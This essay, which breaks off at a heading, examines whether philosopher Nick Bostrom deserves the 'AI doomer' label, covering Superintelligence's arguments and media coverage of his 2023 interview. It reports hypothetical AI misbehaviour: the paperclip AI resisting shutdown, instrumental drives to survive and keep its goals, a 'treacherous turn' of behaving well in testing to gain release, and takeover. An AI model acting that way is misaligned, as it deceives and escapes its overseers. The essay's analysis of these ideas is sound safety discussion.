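# Nick Bostrom's Image as an AI Doomer

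## Why is Nick Bostrom seen as an AI doomer?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who works on the long-term future of humanity and the risks of advanced technology. He was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and he now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to his biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The institute's researchers were among the first to write about superintelligent AI in academic journals and bestselling books, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) made him famous outside philosophy, and journalists have since often presented him as a prophet of AI catastrophe.

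Bostrom came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for The New Yorker, Khatchadourian (2015) traced the connection to 1996, when Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, joined the Extropy Institute's online discussion group. Members of the Californian organisation advocated artificial superintelligence as a way to achieve those ends. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic.

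Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, and leaves open what such a mind would run on. IBM's chess program Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good only at chess, and a corporation does not because its parts are not integrated enough to form one intellect. One route to superintelligence is an "intelligence explosion", an idea from the statistician I. J. Good in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind.

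Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 journal article. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but gets permanently stuck in a far worse future than was possible.

The control problem, which later writers mostly call alignment, is the problem of making a very capable AI do what its makers intend. Bostrom described the basic worry in the abstract of a 2003 paper: designers choose a superintelligence's original motivations, and they have to get them right from the start because the machine may become too powerful for anyone to stop. In the same abstract, he said superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made, and raised the question of whether to speed up or slow down its development.

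### What "doomer" can mean

"Doomer" is an informal, often hostile word with several meanings. Some people use it for a person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and others for a person who opposes building advanced AI. Often it seems to mean only someone who dwells on the dangers, regardless of how likely they think a catastrophe is or what they want AI laboratories to do.

People can expect AI to cause harm and still work on it. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Khatchadourian listened to Bostrom talking with Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning who then worked at Google. Hinton placed himself in the "hopeless" camp and expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". People can also study disasters without expecting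 them, as air-crash investigators do. Bostrom's long record of writing about danger therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks disaster is or whether he wants the technology, so each meaning of "doomer" needs to be checked separately against what he has written and said.

### How the image formed

The image most associated with Bostrom is the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI has the goal of making paper clips. It gathers resources because more resources mean more paper clips, and it takes steps to stay on because it can't make any if someone switches it off. People also need resources, so they are in its way. The AI destroys humanity even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

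Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opened by suggesting that humanity may be ended by a machine whose goal is to make more paper clips, and added "So says Nick Bostrom". Chen explained only afterwards that Bostrom devised the example to expose the mistake of imagining a superintelligence as an especially clever human nerd. The story illustrates well how a harmless goal can go wrong, but it is absurd as a forecast, which is how a reader who stopped after Chen's first lines would have taken it.

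Elon Musk then promoted *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Bill Gates also recommended the book, and said in a talk in China that he could not understand how people failed to see the size of the challenge. Musk's comparison was close to the book. In Khatchadourian's summary, AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and risks causing extinction if nobody manages its development carefully, a condition Musk's tweet left out.

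Conn (2015) observed that *Superintelligence* had quickly linked Bostrom to worries about AI, although he was interested in anything that might become an existential risk. Her post, *From The New Yorker*, was written for the Future of Life Institute, where Bostrom was a scientific adviser. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a broader book on existential risks but grew too long for it.

Headlines from these years vary in how well they match their articles. The Irish Times' *Is artificial intelligence the greatest threat to humankind?* had the subheading "AI could lead to human extinction, says philosopher Nick Bostrom", which fairly reports a possibility. The article's opening lines went further, saying that "serious thinkers" believed a computer takeover was only a question of when. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) asked in its headline whether we can control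 AI. Its text reported that AI topped the institute's list of existential threats, and quoted Bostrom's line that before an intelligence explosion "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb".

The New Yorker profile has the widest gap between its headlines and its content. It was titled "The Doomsday Invention", its web page was titled "The Philosopher of Doomsday", and its subtitle offered a choice between utopia and destruction. But Khatchadourian wrote that when Bostrom turned to the question of extinction in the 1990s, he did not think doomsday was imminent and took an insurance agent's interest in risk. Khatchadourian also followed him to that Royal Society meeting, where Bostrom told a hall full of AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence as far as it could go. He called the technology the portal humanity has to pass through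 to reach its long-term potential. Bostrom was trying to reassure a wary audience that he was no Luddite, which somewhat weakens the remark as evidence of his views, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that he opposed building AI.

The pattern has lasted. In September 2025, Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* had a headline about a dire warning, but the article called him a "fretful optimist" and quoted his hope that people would one day look back on the lives of 2025 with horror because their own had become so much better. In May 2026, Steven Levy's interview for WIRED, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, described his earlier "dark musings on AI" as having made him "a doomer godfather", in contrast to his new paper on when to launch superintelligence. Futurism's *Matrix Math*, a write-up of that interview, described him as drifting towards doomerism "for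 a while" and then changing course. The two differ on when he was a doomer, as Levy's example was the 2014 book, while Futurism pointed to 2019, when Bostrom warned that AI was a greater risk than climate change. Both apply the label to his past, as part of a story about a change of mind. That story dates back to at least July 2024, when Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter titled part of an interview "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?"

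### The case for the label

People who call Bostrom a doomer are responding to his arguments as well as to headlines. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a hostile talk from October 2016, credited Bostrom's book with a real argument. It said the book "synthesizes the alarmist view of AI" and makes a dangerous intelligence explosion look inevitable on modest assumptions. A critic can make a similar case from views that Khatchadourian reported.

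In his first paper on the subject, in the 1990s, Bostrom wrote that people would probably create superior artificial intellects even if nobody could guarantee they were harmless. He argues that solving the control problem may take longer than building the AI, and that there may be little warning. The gap between a village idiot and a genius looks enormous to us, but a machine might cross it easily, so years of slow progress might raise no alarm until the last step. Halfway measures may also fail. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that goal-seeking processes might arise even inside an "oracle" that only answers yes or no. He has also suggested that a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers, and that nearly always destroys it, may explain the apparent absence of alien civilisations.

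Someone who holds all of this, the critic says, expects catastrophe, and it hardly matters what he calls himself.

The argument is serious, but it also needs the premise that people will not do enough about the control problem in time. Bostrom did not grant that premise at the Royal Society. When an audience member objected that nobody could hope to contain a highly adaptive AI, Bostrom said he was "a little frustrated". He complained that one camp thinks the problem is hopeless and the other thinks it will solve itself, and that both views imply nobody has to make any effort now. If he had thought the effort would fail, he would have had no reason to be annoyed by the first camp.

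The criticism that Bostrom dwells on the dangers of AI is much easier to support, since he has more or less conceded it. He told Khatchadourian that people say a lot more about the risks than about the upsides. He explained that there is more to say about the risks, and that mapping the pitfalls is more useful than deciding how to furnish a palace a thousand years from now.

Bostrom's emphasis on existential risk also rests partly on arithmetic. He reasons that if there is a one per cent chance that a vast civilisation of digital minds will come to exist, cutting an existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. With N for the number of future lives, the expected gain is N × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, which reaches the stated 10²⁰ lives when N is 10⁴². (The "trillions" of minds in Khatchadourian's account would be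 far too few.) The result depends mostly on the size of N and would stand even if the probability of disaster were tiny, so a person who accepts it has reason to spend a career on extinction without thinking it likely. The argument therefore does not show that Bostrom expects the worst, though one can reasonably distrust an ethical method that turns minute probabilities into overwhelming duties.

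Some of the hostility in 2015 was about timing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni accepted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, but he objected that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, a forecast that has failed. Bostrom thought then that AI might well arrive within the lifetimes of people already living, and he looked like an alarmist partly because he took this seriously.

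### The opposite charge

Other critics have found Bostrom too hopeful about technology, or at least too enamoured of it. They can point to much that he has said and written. He described his background to Khatchadourian as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading", which included a demand for life-extension pills. In 2008 he wrote an essay as a call to action from a future utopia, urging readers to defeat ageing and eventually move their minds to more durable media. In 2025 Futurism quoted him as saying that "the goal is full unemployment", which he meant as a good thing.

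Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and critic of the technology industry, made the sharpest version of the charge in the New Yorker profile. He said the argument over AI risk was really about religion rather than technology, with people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition and dramatising their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario. On this view, the hope of paradise and the fear of doom have the same source. Khatchadourian, who wrote the profile, more mildly wondered whether transhumanist longings lay behind Bostrom's habit of giving machines nearly divine abilities.

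Bostrom bases his argument for expecting extreme outcomes on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Given enough time, then, life is unlikely to go on much as it is now, and humanity will more likely become something far greater or perish. Readers who reject the conjecture will find both Bostrom's hopes and his fears inflated, and even if it is true, it doesn't establish which outcome is more likely.

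The word "utopian" is also only partly correct. Bostrom declined to offer Khatchadourian a blueprint for the ideal society, and imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and thinking of no advantage except more bananas. But he plainly wants the transformation, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a man who wants to stop AI.

### What he calls himself

In IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom was asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about superintelligence and answered, "You could put me down as a frightened optimist." He disliked the choice, which seemed to him to be between two kinds of naivety and bias, one cheerful and one despondent. The interview is undated but was online by September 2019, so he said this at least several years before *Deep Utopia* (2024), the book that prompted much of the talk about a conversion. He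 similarly called himself "a fretful optimist" to Levy in 2026.

He expressed a similar view in a June 2024 podcast. According to Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* (2024), an automated summary of the conversation, he thought optimism and pessimism were both important and saw both in himself. He suspected that whether someone becomes a doomer or an accelerationist, a person who wants faster AI progress, often reflects temperament more than evidence, and he criticised the competition to hold the most hardcore attitude. According to the summary, he also called a permanent ban on AI undesirable but thought a coordinated pause among the leading laboratories could reduce the risk of a race. The summary paraphrases him, so its exact wording is only weak evidence of what he said.

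A self-description is weak evidence, since hardly anyone volunteers for a hostile label. A probability of catastrophe would be more informative, but Khatchadourian noted that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions, and the numbers in the profile measure other things. The even chance of human-level AI by 2050 was the median answer in Bostrom's poll of researchers, and it concerned when such AI would arrive, not whether it would do harm. The one per cent in his arithmetic was a supposition about a flourishing future. Without a figure from Bostrom, journalists have described the risk in words. In Levy's account of the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers running "a small chance" of annihilation, while in Futurism's account, advanced AI "may well result in the extinction of humankind".

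## How did "Superintelligence" weigh the benefits of AI against the risks?

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014, and the main text of the first edition is 260 pages long. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (Brundage, 2015) divides the book roughly as its subtitle does: how people might build a superintelligence, why the default result would probably be a catastrophe, and what they could do about it. Bostrom compares the benefits with the risks late in the book, mostly in chapter 14, and his comparison is less one-sided than the book's reputation suggests.

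### The argument for doom by default

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?", presents the core of its argument on pages 115 and 116. Bostrom starts from the possibility that a fast intelligence explosion could give the first superintelligence a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it from imposing its goals on the world. The outcome would then depend on those goals.

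According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal. He thinks such a machine would be technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare.

A machine built to calculate pi goes wrong in the same way as one built to make paper clips, though both goals sound harmless. Bostrom generalizes this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, including surviving, acquiring resources, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking and developing better technology (pp. 109–113). Humans might threaten the machine's project, and they consist of atoms it could use for something else. Bostrom concludes that the outcome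 "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct" (p. 116).

Bostrom says that the first superintelligence may have some random or crudely simple goal "absent a special effort", so the "default" is what happens if people build the machine without solving the control problem. Catastrophe could be the default and still be unlikely, if people are likely to make that effort. He also calls catastrophe only a "plausible" default, and admits that the reasoning has loose ends. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's premises and conclusions. On the map, the danger of extinction supports a further conclusion that developers need to design an AI's values, because confining a superintelligence would be unreliable.

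Chapter 8 would be much less worrying if the special effort were easy, but Bostrom gives several reasons to think it isn't. Developers may choose a goal that sounds right but has horrible results. An AI with the goal "Make us smile" might paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles (p. 120). It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is still to make people smile, so it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only to pursue that goal.

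Testing may not help either, because an AI with bad goals and enough intelligence would behave well in the laboratory in order to be released. Bostrom calls its later change of conduct the "treacherous turn" (pp. 116–119). He imagines decades in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude from solid data that smarter AI is safer. That pattern would end suddenly once an AI was strong enough to overcome human opposition.

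Bostrom argues that competition between AI teams increases the risk. In his simple model of a race, all teams are equally capable and spending money on safety slows a team down (p. 247). The team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium no team spends anything on safety. The danger falls when teams differ more in ability or have a stake in each other's success, and it rises with the number of competitors. Surprisingly, it also rises on average when teams know more about their own and their rivals' progress.

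Some critics rejected the opening premise. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2014 that intelligence is just a name for skill at many mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and one project could not plausibly race ahead of the whole world. This is a serious objection to the takeover story, but it doesn't address the risks of a world with many competing AIs. Bostrom devotes chapter 11 to that world, and his worries include mass unemployment and a population of digital minds that grows until most of them live at subsistence level.

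In his reply, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar instead argues that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. But whether those outcomes are very improbable is the point in dispute, and people usually solve hard engineering problems by failing a few times first. Bostrom thinks this problem is different because a superintelligence with bad goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. In the preface, he writes, "It also looks like we will only get one chance" (p. vii).

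### The sparrows and the bomb

The book opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide to find an owl chick and raise it to help them. Scronkfinkle, a fretful, one-eyed sparrow, says this will surely be their undoing and asks whether they shouldn't first think about how to tame an owl. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which they find very difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends, and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. Although Scronkfinkle talks like a doomer, he is asking the flock to work out how to tame an owl before they raise one.

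Bostrom expresses more doubt in the preface than in the fable. He writes that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" (p. viii), and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He also says he may have missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions. He still thinks the alternative views are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

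In the book's bleakest passage, near the end on page 259, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Newspapers liked the line, but his views are clearer in the rest of the passage. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but in this case there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adults. Bostrom thinks the chance that all of them will put it down is "almost negligible", because "some little idiot" is bound to press the button to see what happens. He recommends a "bitter determination to be as competent as we can", as if preparing for an exam that will either realise our dreams or obliterate them.

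This is pessimism about people's ability to hold back, and it helps explain why the final chapters don't call for a ban. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, read the book as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a small set of government-approved researchers allowed to work on it. Page 253 partly supports this reading, since Bostrom says there that an international project to build superintelligence would need extremely tight control and might have to isolate its scientists physically. For now, though, he proposes much milder measures: a shared moral norm that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, more research on strategy and safety, and more support for the people who do it (pp. 254–259). Brundage complained that the book had few concrete suggestions for acting on its concerns.

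### Which technology should come first?

Chapter 14 begins with two ways of judging a policy (p. 228). From the person-affecting perspective, a policy is good if it serves the interests of people who already exist or who will exist regardless of the policy. From the impersonal perspective, everybody counts equally, including people who will exist only if the policy goes ahead, and creating more happy lives has great value. Bostrom starts with the impersonal perspective, under which the stakes are enormous because a catastrophe would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

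Even on this view there is a case for hurrying. A superintelligence would be dangerous to create, but once under control it would protect people from many other dangers (pp. 230–231). It could almost eliminate the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Bostrom considers those risks fairly small over the relevant period and cares more about the ones people create, such as accidents with synthetic biology or molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes with such technologies, and if it were in charge of the world it could also end wars and arms races.

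The order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive matters because superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Humanity would face only the danger from superintelligence if it came first, but both dangers if nanotechnology did. Bostrom concludes that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is "the riskiest of all technologies" (p. 231). He repeated this argument in 2023.

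Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, that AI carries a 30% risk, and that a controlled superintelligence would remove the other two risks. If AI comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three risks, and its chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63%. In this example, developing AI first is safer, even though AI is six times as risky as either of the other technologies.

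If researchers use the wait to cut AI's risk to 10%, the chance of survival with AI last becomes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, and waiting is clearly better. The two policies break even when the wait brings AI's risk down to about 22%, so the better choice depends on how fast the risk falls. It also depends on the other dangers. If biotechnology and nanotechnology carried a 20% risk each, humanity would have only a 64% chance of surviving until AI arrived, and waiting would be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe.

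Bostrom writes that there are "several quite strong reasons" to believe that an intelligence explosion will become significantly less dangerous over a period of decades (p. 231). The main one is that people had only recently noticed the control problem, and progress on it might continue for a century or more. Most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old, and some dated from when he was writing the book. Humanity might also become more peaceful, better coordinated and saner in the meantime, although he leaves readers to decide how optimistic to be about that (p. 232).

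He then asks what harm a delay would do, and distinguishes two kinds of risk (pp. 233–234). A "state risk" grows the longer people stay in a situation, like the risk to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. A "step risk" comes with a transition and depends mostly on preparation. For example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thinks that creating superintelligence might be a step risk, and that the state risk of staying at the technological level of 2014 was low. A ten-year delay would therefore add very little danger and might allow much better preparation. For similar reasons, he tentatively concludes that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable from the impersonal perspective (p. 241).

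*Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, includes Kenzi Amodei's objection that waiting to develop AI may be riskier than Bostrom thinks. There are about 10²² visible stars and no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a star's formation and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that took over its home planet and spread through space would be as visible as the aliens. Some other danger that arrives before AI would have to be responsible. Much of this is guesswork. The hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us, and one commenter on the post pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading through space.

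### What he thought in 2003

By then, Bostrom had been considering for at least a decade whether to speed up or delay AI development. The last section of his 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is headed "Should development be delayed or accelerated?" and begins with the benefits. A superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and could offer people an indefinite lifespan. The risks include a machine built to serve only its makers, one that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its makers made a mistake, and a world that looks desirable but has lost something essential to human flourishing.

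The paper sets out the order-of-arrival argument, again with nanotechnology as the rival danger, and concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seems to be the way to minimise the overall risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bostrom began as an opponent of AI. In the 2014 book, he identified the assumption behind such arguments, that superintelligence is equally risky whenever people create it (p. 231). Once he dropped that assumption, he became more sympathetic to delay. He moved towards caution between 2003 and 2014 by adding a consideration to an argument he still took seriously.

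### The people alive now

The conclusion changes again in the section of *Superintelligence* titled "The person-affecting perspective favors speed" (starting on p. 245). By default, almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century. If the transition to superintelligence goes well, the superintelligence could almost certainly find ways to keep those still living alive indefinitely, in youthful health or as minds running on computers. People alive today therefore have a strong reason to want it soon. Bostrom thinks that, for them, the greater chance of living to see it probably outweighs any increase in existential risk from faster progress in hardware and similar technologies (p. 246).

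In an endnote, Bostrom makes a rough calculation (pp. 301–302). He assumes that 1% of the world's present population dies each year and that the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction, a figure he picked arbitrarily. Bringing the explosion forward by a year would then save about 1% of those people, so it would be worth accepting an increase in the risk to about 21%.

But in the same note, Bostrom points out that most deaths occur among the old and the frail, so most people's chance of dying in the coming year is much lower than 1%. If the explosion were a year away, a majority would gladly wait another year to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If they voted again every year, they might keep postponing it for ever, even though everyone who ever lives agrees that it should happen at some point. Bostrom doubts that this would happen in practice, since people fail to coordinate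 and care about things other than survival. In 2026, he wrote a full paper based on the person-affecting case.

*Superintelligence 27* adds, however, that people who already have a reasonable chance of a very long life through other technologies have much more to lose, so they should become afraid of existential risk again. The person-affecting case for developing superintelligence quickly is strongest when it is people's only chance of a very long life.

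Bostrom doesn't say outright which perspective is correct. He introduces the distinction as a rough first approximation, and gives most of chapter 14 to the impersonal perspective and little more than a page to the person-affecting one. He opens that page with a blog comment from someone who wants technology to go faster and doesn't see why they should care about the world after their death, and says he fears the commenter may speak for many. This unflattering introduction suggests that his sympathies in 2014 were mostly with the impersonal side.

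### Is it a pessimistic book?

By page count, "Superintelligence" is mostly about danger. Chapter 8 is only 12 pages long, but chapters 5 to 7 lead up to it, and the four chapters together take up 49 pages. The largely grim chapter on competing AIs adds 26. Another 75 pages, in chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13, are about how to control a superintelligence or choose its values. That is 150 of the book's 260 pages, or 58%. No chapter is about the benefits, which get a few scattered pages.

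Half of those 150 pages, however, are about how to prevent the catastrophe, which would be pointless if it were certain. Bostrom describes his outlook as "more polarized" than that of the AI researchers he surveyed, since he considers an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than anything in between (p. 20). He doesn't say how he divides the probability between the two extremes. The average estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 7.6% among the leading researchers in the survey and 17.2% across all the groups (p. 265). He also thought the respondents gave too little weight to AI arriving late, and wrote that it would be "overly pessimistic" to be confident that humanity is doomed (p. 234). The book's pessimism is mainly about people's poor preparation, which they can change.

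In *Letter from Utopia*, an undated interview about the book, Fitch suggested that it might have caused much more panic if more readers could picture its bleakest scenarios. Bostrom answered that "panic is not what we need". He said that he had achieved one of his aims, which was to draw attention to the risk, and that the subject no longer needed more concern. He found the good outcomes harder to convey, and said that trying to do so sometimes felt like living in a room with a low ceiling. He told Fitch that the sense of a "huge prize that is ours to lose" largely drove his work.

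The potential benefit is what Bostrom calls humanity's cosmic endowment, the resources that a civilisation from Earth could one day use across space. He calculates that if the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive (p. 250). In the book's last sentence, he hopes for "a compassionate and jubilant use" of the endowment (p. 260).

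## Did Bostrom turn away from AI risk in 2023 and 2024?

Much of the talk about a conversion goes back to Florence Read's (2023) video interview with Bostrom, which the British website UnHerd published on 10 November 2023. Britain had just hosted an international AI summit, and the White House had issued an executive order on AI. Bostrom, who was used to people treating the subject as science fiction, was struck by how far public discussion had shifted in six to twelve months. He still thought that people were not worried enough about AI risk, but he had added a second worry, and some people wrongly concluded from the interview that he had changed sides.

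### What he told UnHerd

Most of the interview is about danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023) that this discussion takes up roughly the first 80%. Bostrom said that no obvious barrier would stop AI systems from outgrowing human control within a year or two, though he added that this was not necessarily the most likely outcome. New abilities can appear suddenly as a system grows, because it may perform a task poorly for a long time and then learn the underlying principle.

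He also said that governments have long been able to record people's calls and messages but needed human analysts to read them. With AI, a government could analyse everybody's political opinions at once and send each citizen personalised propaganda, and a powerful enough regime might make itself impossible to overthrow. He said the hard part of alignment is finding a method that keeps working when the AI is smarter than the people who built it, and that they might have to get it right on the first try.

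Read then asked about the upsides. Bostrom called them enormous and said it would be "tragic", a word he had also used at the Royal Society in 2015, if humanity never developed advanced AI. But in the past year or so he had started "slightly worrying" that concern about AI might overshoot and end in a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops it. He thought this was still unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He said that people move in herds and might stigmatise AI until nobody could say anything good about it, and that if attitudes kept changing at the past year's pace for several more years, the result would be more or less a permanent ban.

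Bostrom thought the best level of concern about AI was "slightly greater than what we currently have", and he wanted concern to rise to that level and no further. He thought AI was more dangerous than most people had realised.

Bostrom would consider a permanent ban an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. In the full conversation he said a society might get stuck with one because AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship could lock in whatever orthodoxy prevails in five or ten years, including an orthodoxy against AI. He had discussed the same tools earlier as a route to tyranny. A society that decided to wait a thousand years would also probably not keep to that plan. It might die out from synthetic biology, for example, a risk that connects to his old argument about the order in which technologies arrive.

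In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that people would keep postponing superintelligent AI forever, but by 2023 he took the possibility more seriously. He presented it as a slight worry, and he was extrapolating from a single unusual year, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Did he regret his focus on risk?

UnHerd's condensed written version of the conversation omits the most disputed exchange, which Mowshowitz quotes from a longer transcript. Read asked Bostrom whether he regretted his focus on risk. He began, "Yeah, because I think, now", then broke off and explained why the focus had been necessary. He said it should have been obvious for decades that AI would eventually succeed and that controlling it would be hard, yet perhaps 10,000 people were building AI while "like five or something" thought about control. Now that more people recognised the problem, he saw less need to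 add to the "concern bucket".

Read suggested that the "doomerist work" was done and that Bostrom could move on to other things. Bostrom again said "Yeah", but added that some people were still dismissing the risks and that there should be more concern.

After "Yeah, because", Bostrom gives a reason to stop adding to a pile that he thinks was once much too small, which is no reason to wish he had done something else. Taken alone, the phrase sounds like an admission of regret, and Mowshowitz read it that way. He was puzzled, since Bostrom's other remarks implied that he had been right to raise the alarm in 2014 and for years afterwards. Mowshowitz guessed that Bostrom regretted having talked only about risk and never about overshoot. But the "yeah" probably tells us little, because Bostrom starts most of his answers in this part of the transcript with "yeah" or "yes", including one to a remark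 about picking your poison.

### How people reported the interview

Jordan Chase-Young posted the transcript on Twitter with an introduction that began "FINALLY" and said that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". He left out that Bostrom wanted more concern, though the full transcript included this. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, writing "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." This was a joke about the investor Peter Thiel, who according to Mowshowitz had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist, apparently without irony.

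The Daily Beast's "AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It: They're Going Too Far" had a subheading that said one of the biggest doomsayers had done "an about-face". But the article acknowledged that Bostrom thought concern was still too low, that overshoot was unlikely, and that hostile AI was the likelier danger. Bostrom was also the only doomer it presented as admitting anything. It described the other two it discussed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, as still sounding the alarm. The writer was also arguing that exaggerated fears had done great harm by holding back nuclear power and genetic engineering, and presenting Bostrom as a convert supported that argument.

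UnHerd erred in the other direction with the title "Nick Bostrom: How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", since Bostrom had said that AI could make tyranny possible, not that it would lead there. Someone who saw only the headlines might have thought he was predicting a dictatorship in one interview and apologising for his pessimism in another, but both headlines came from the same conversation.

Mowshowitz called Chase-Young's description "highly misleading", but did not call it a lie. He did find a real shift in Bostrom's emphasis. In an older question-and-answer session, when asked whether people should build AI, Bostrom had said "not any time soon", though he supported building it once somebody knew how to do so safely.

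### Pessimists who also want AI

People who took the interview as a recantation assumed that a doomer would be content if nobody ever built advanced AI. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that people who believed this "just haven't been paying attention". MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is far more pessimistic than Bostrom has ever been in public. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term.

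Yet Bensinger had written in June 2022, more than a year before the interview, that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of mental work people do. MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, has said similar things, though he has also suggested air strikes on rogue data centres to enforce an AI treaty. Bostrom's "tragic" remark therefore cannot show that he isn't a doomer, because some of the most committed doomers agree with it. The remark does count against the idea that he wants AI never to exist, but he had already rejected that idea in 2015.

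Bensinger agreed that overshoot was a real risk, but thought that underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He expected some overreaction in any realistic future where humanity survives, since people rarely get such things exactly right, and a society that takes much too long to build AGI has still avoided the worst outcomes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. More public concern then does good as long as it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of a permanent ban, and the best level of concern is where the two changes are equal. Bostrom thought in 2023 that the world was a little short of that level, while Bensinger thought it was far short.

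Mowshowitz mostly sided with Bensinger and tried to identify why the two differed. Bensinger thinks AI is much harder to stop, so far more concern would be needed to have any effect, and he thinks AGI would very probably be fatal if it came soon. Bostrom seems to worry more about other disasters in the meantime. He also takes the possibility of a permanent ban more seriously, whereas Mowshowitz doubts that cultures get stuck so easily. Mowshowitz put the chance that people indefinitely prevent AGI at more than 1% but less than 10%, assuming that it isn't very hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He also considers a permanent ban far less tragic than everyone dying, which would raise the optimal level of concern in the simple model.

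Much depends on whether a ban could be permanent. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that an overcautious society would have a thousand years to correct its mistake, while one that failed at alignment would have no second chance. This is a strong argument if societies stay free to change their minds. Bostrom feared that surveillance and censorship would take away that freedom, but he did not estimate how likely this was. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, objected to the idea of a single level of concern. He expected society to overreact and underreact at the same time, taking drastic steps that don't help much while neglecting simple ones that would.

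Bostrom's worry about overshoot is compatible with support for a temporary pause, and he distinguished a pause from a permanent ban in the June 2024 podcast that Recall summarised. The description of *AI Utopia* (2024), a September episode of Sam Harris's podcast, listed "twin concerns" that he and Harris had discussed, the possible failure of alignment and the possible failure of progress.

### What "Deep Utopia" is about

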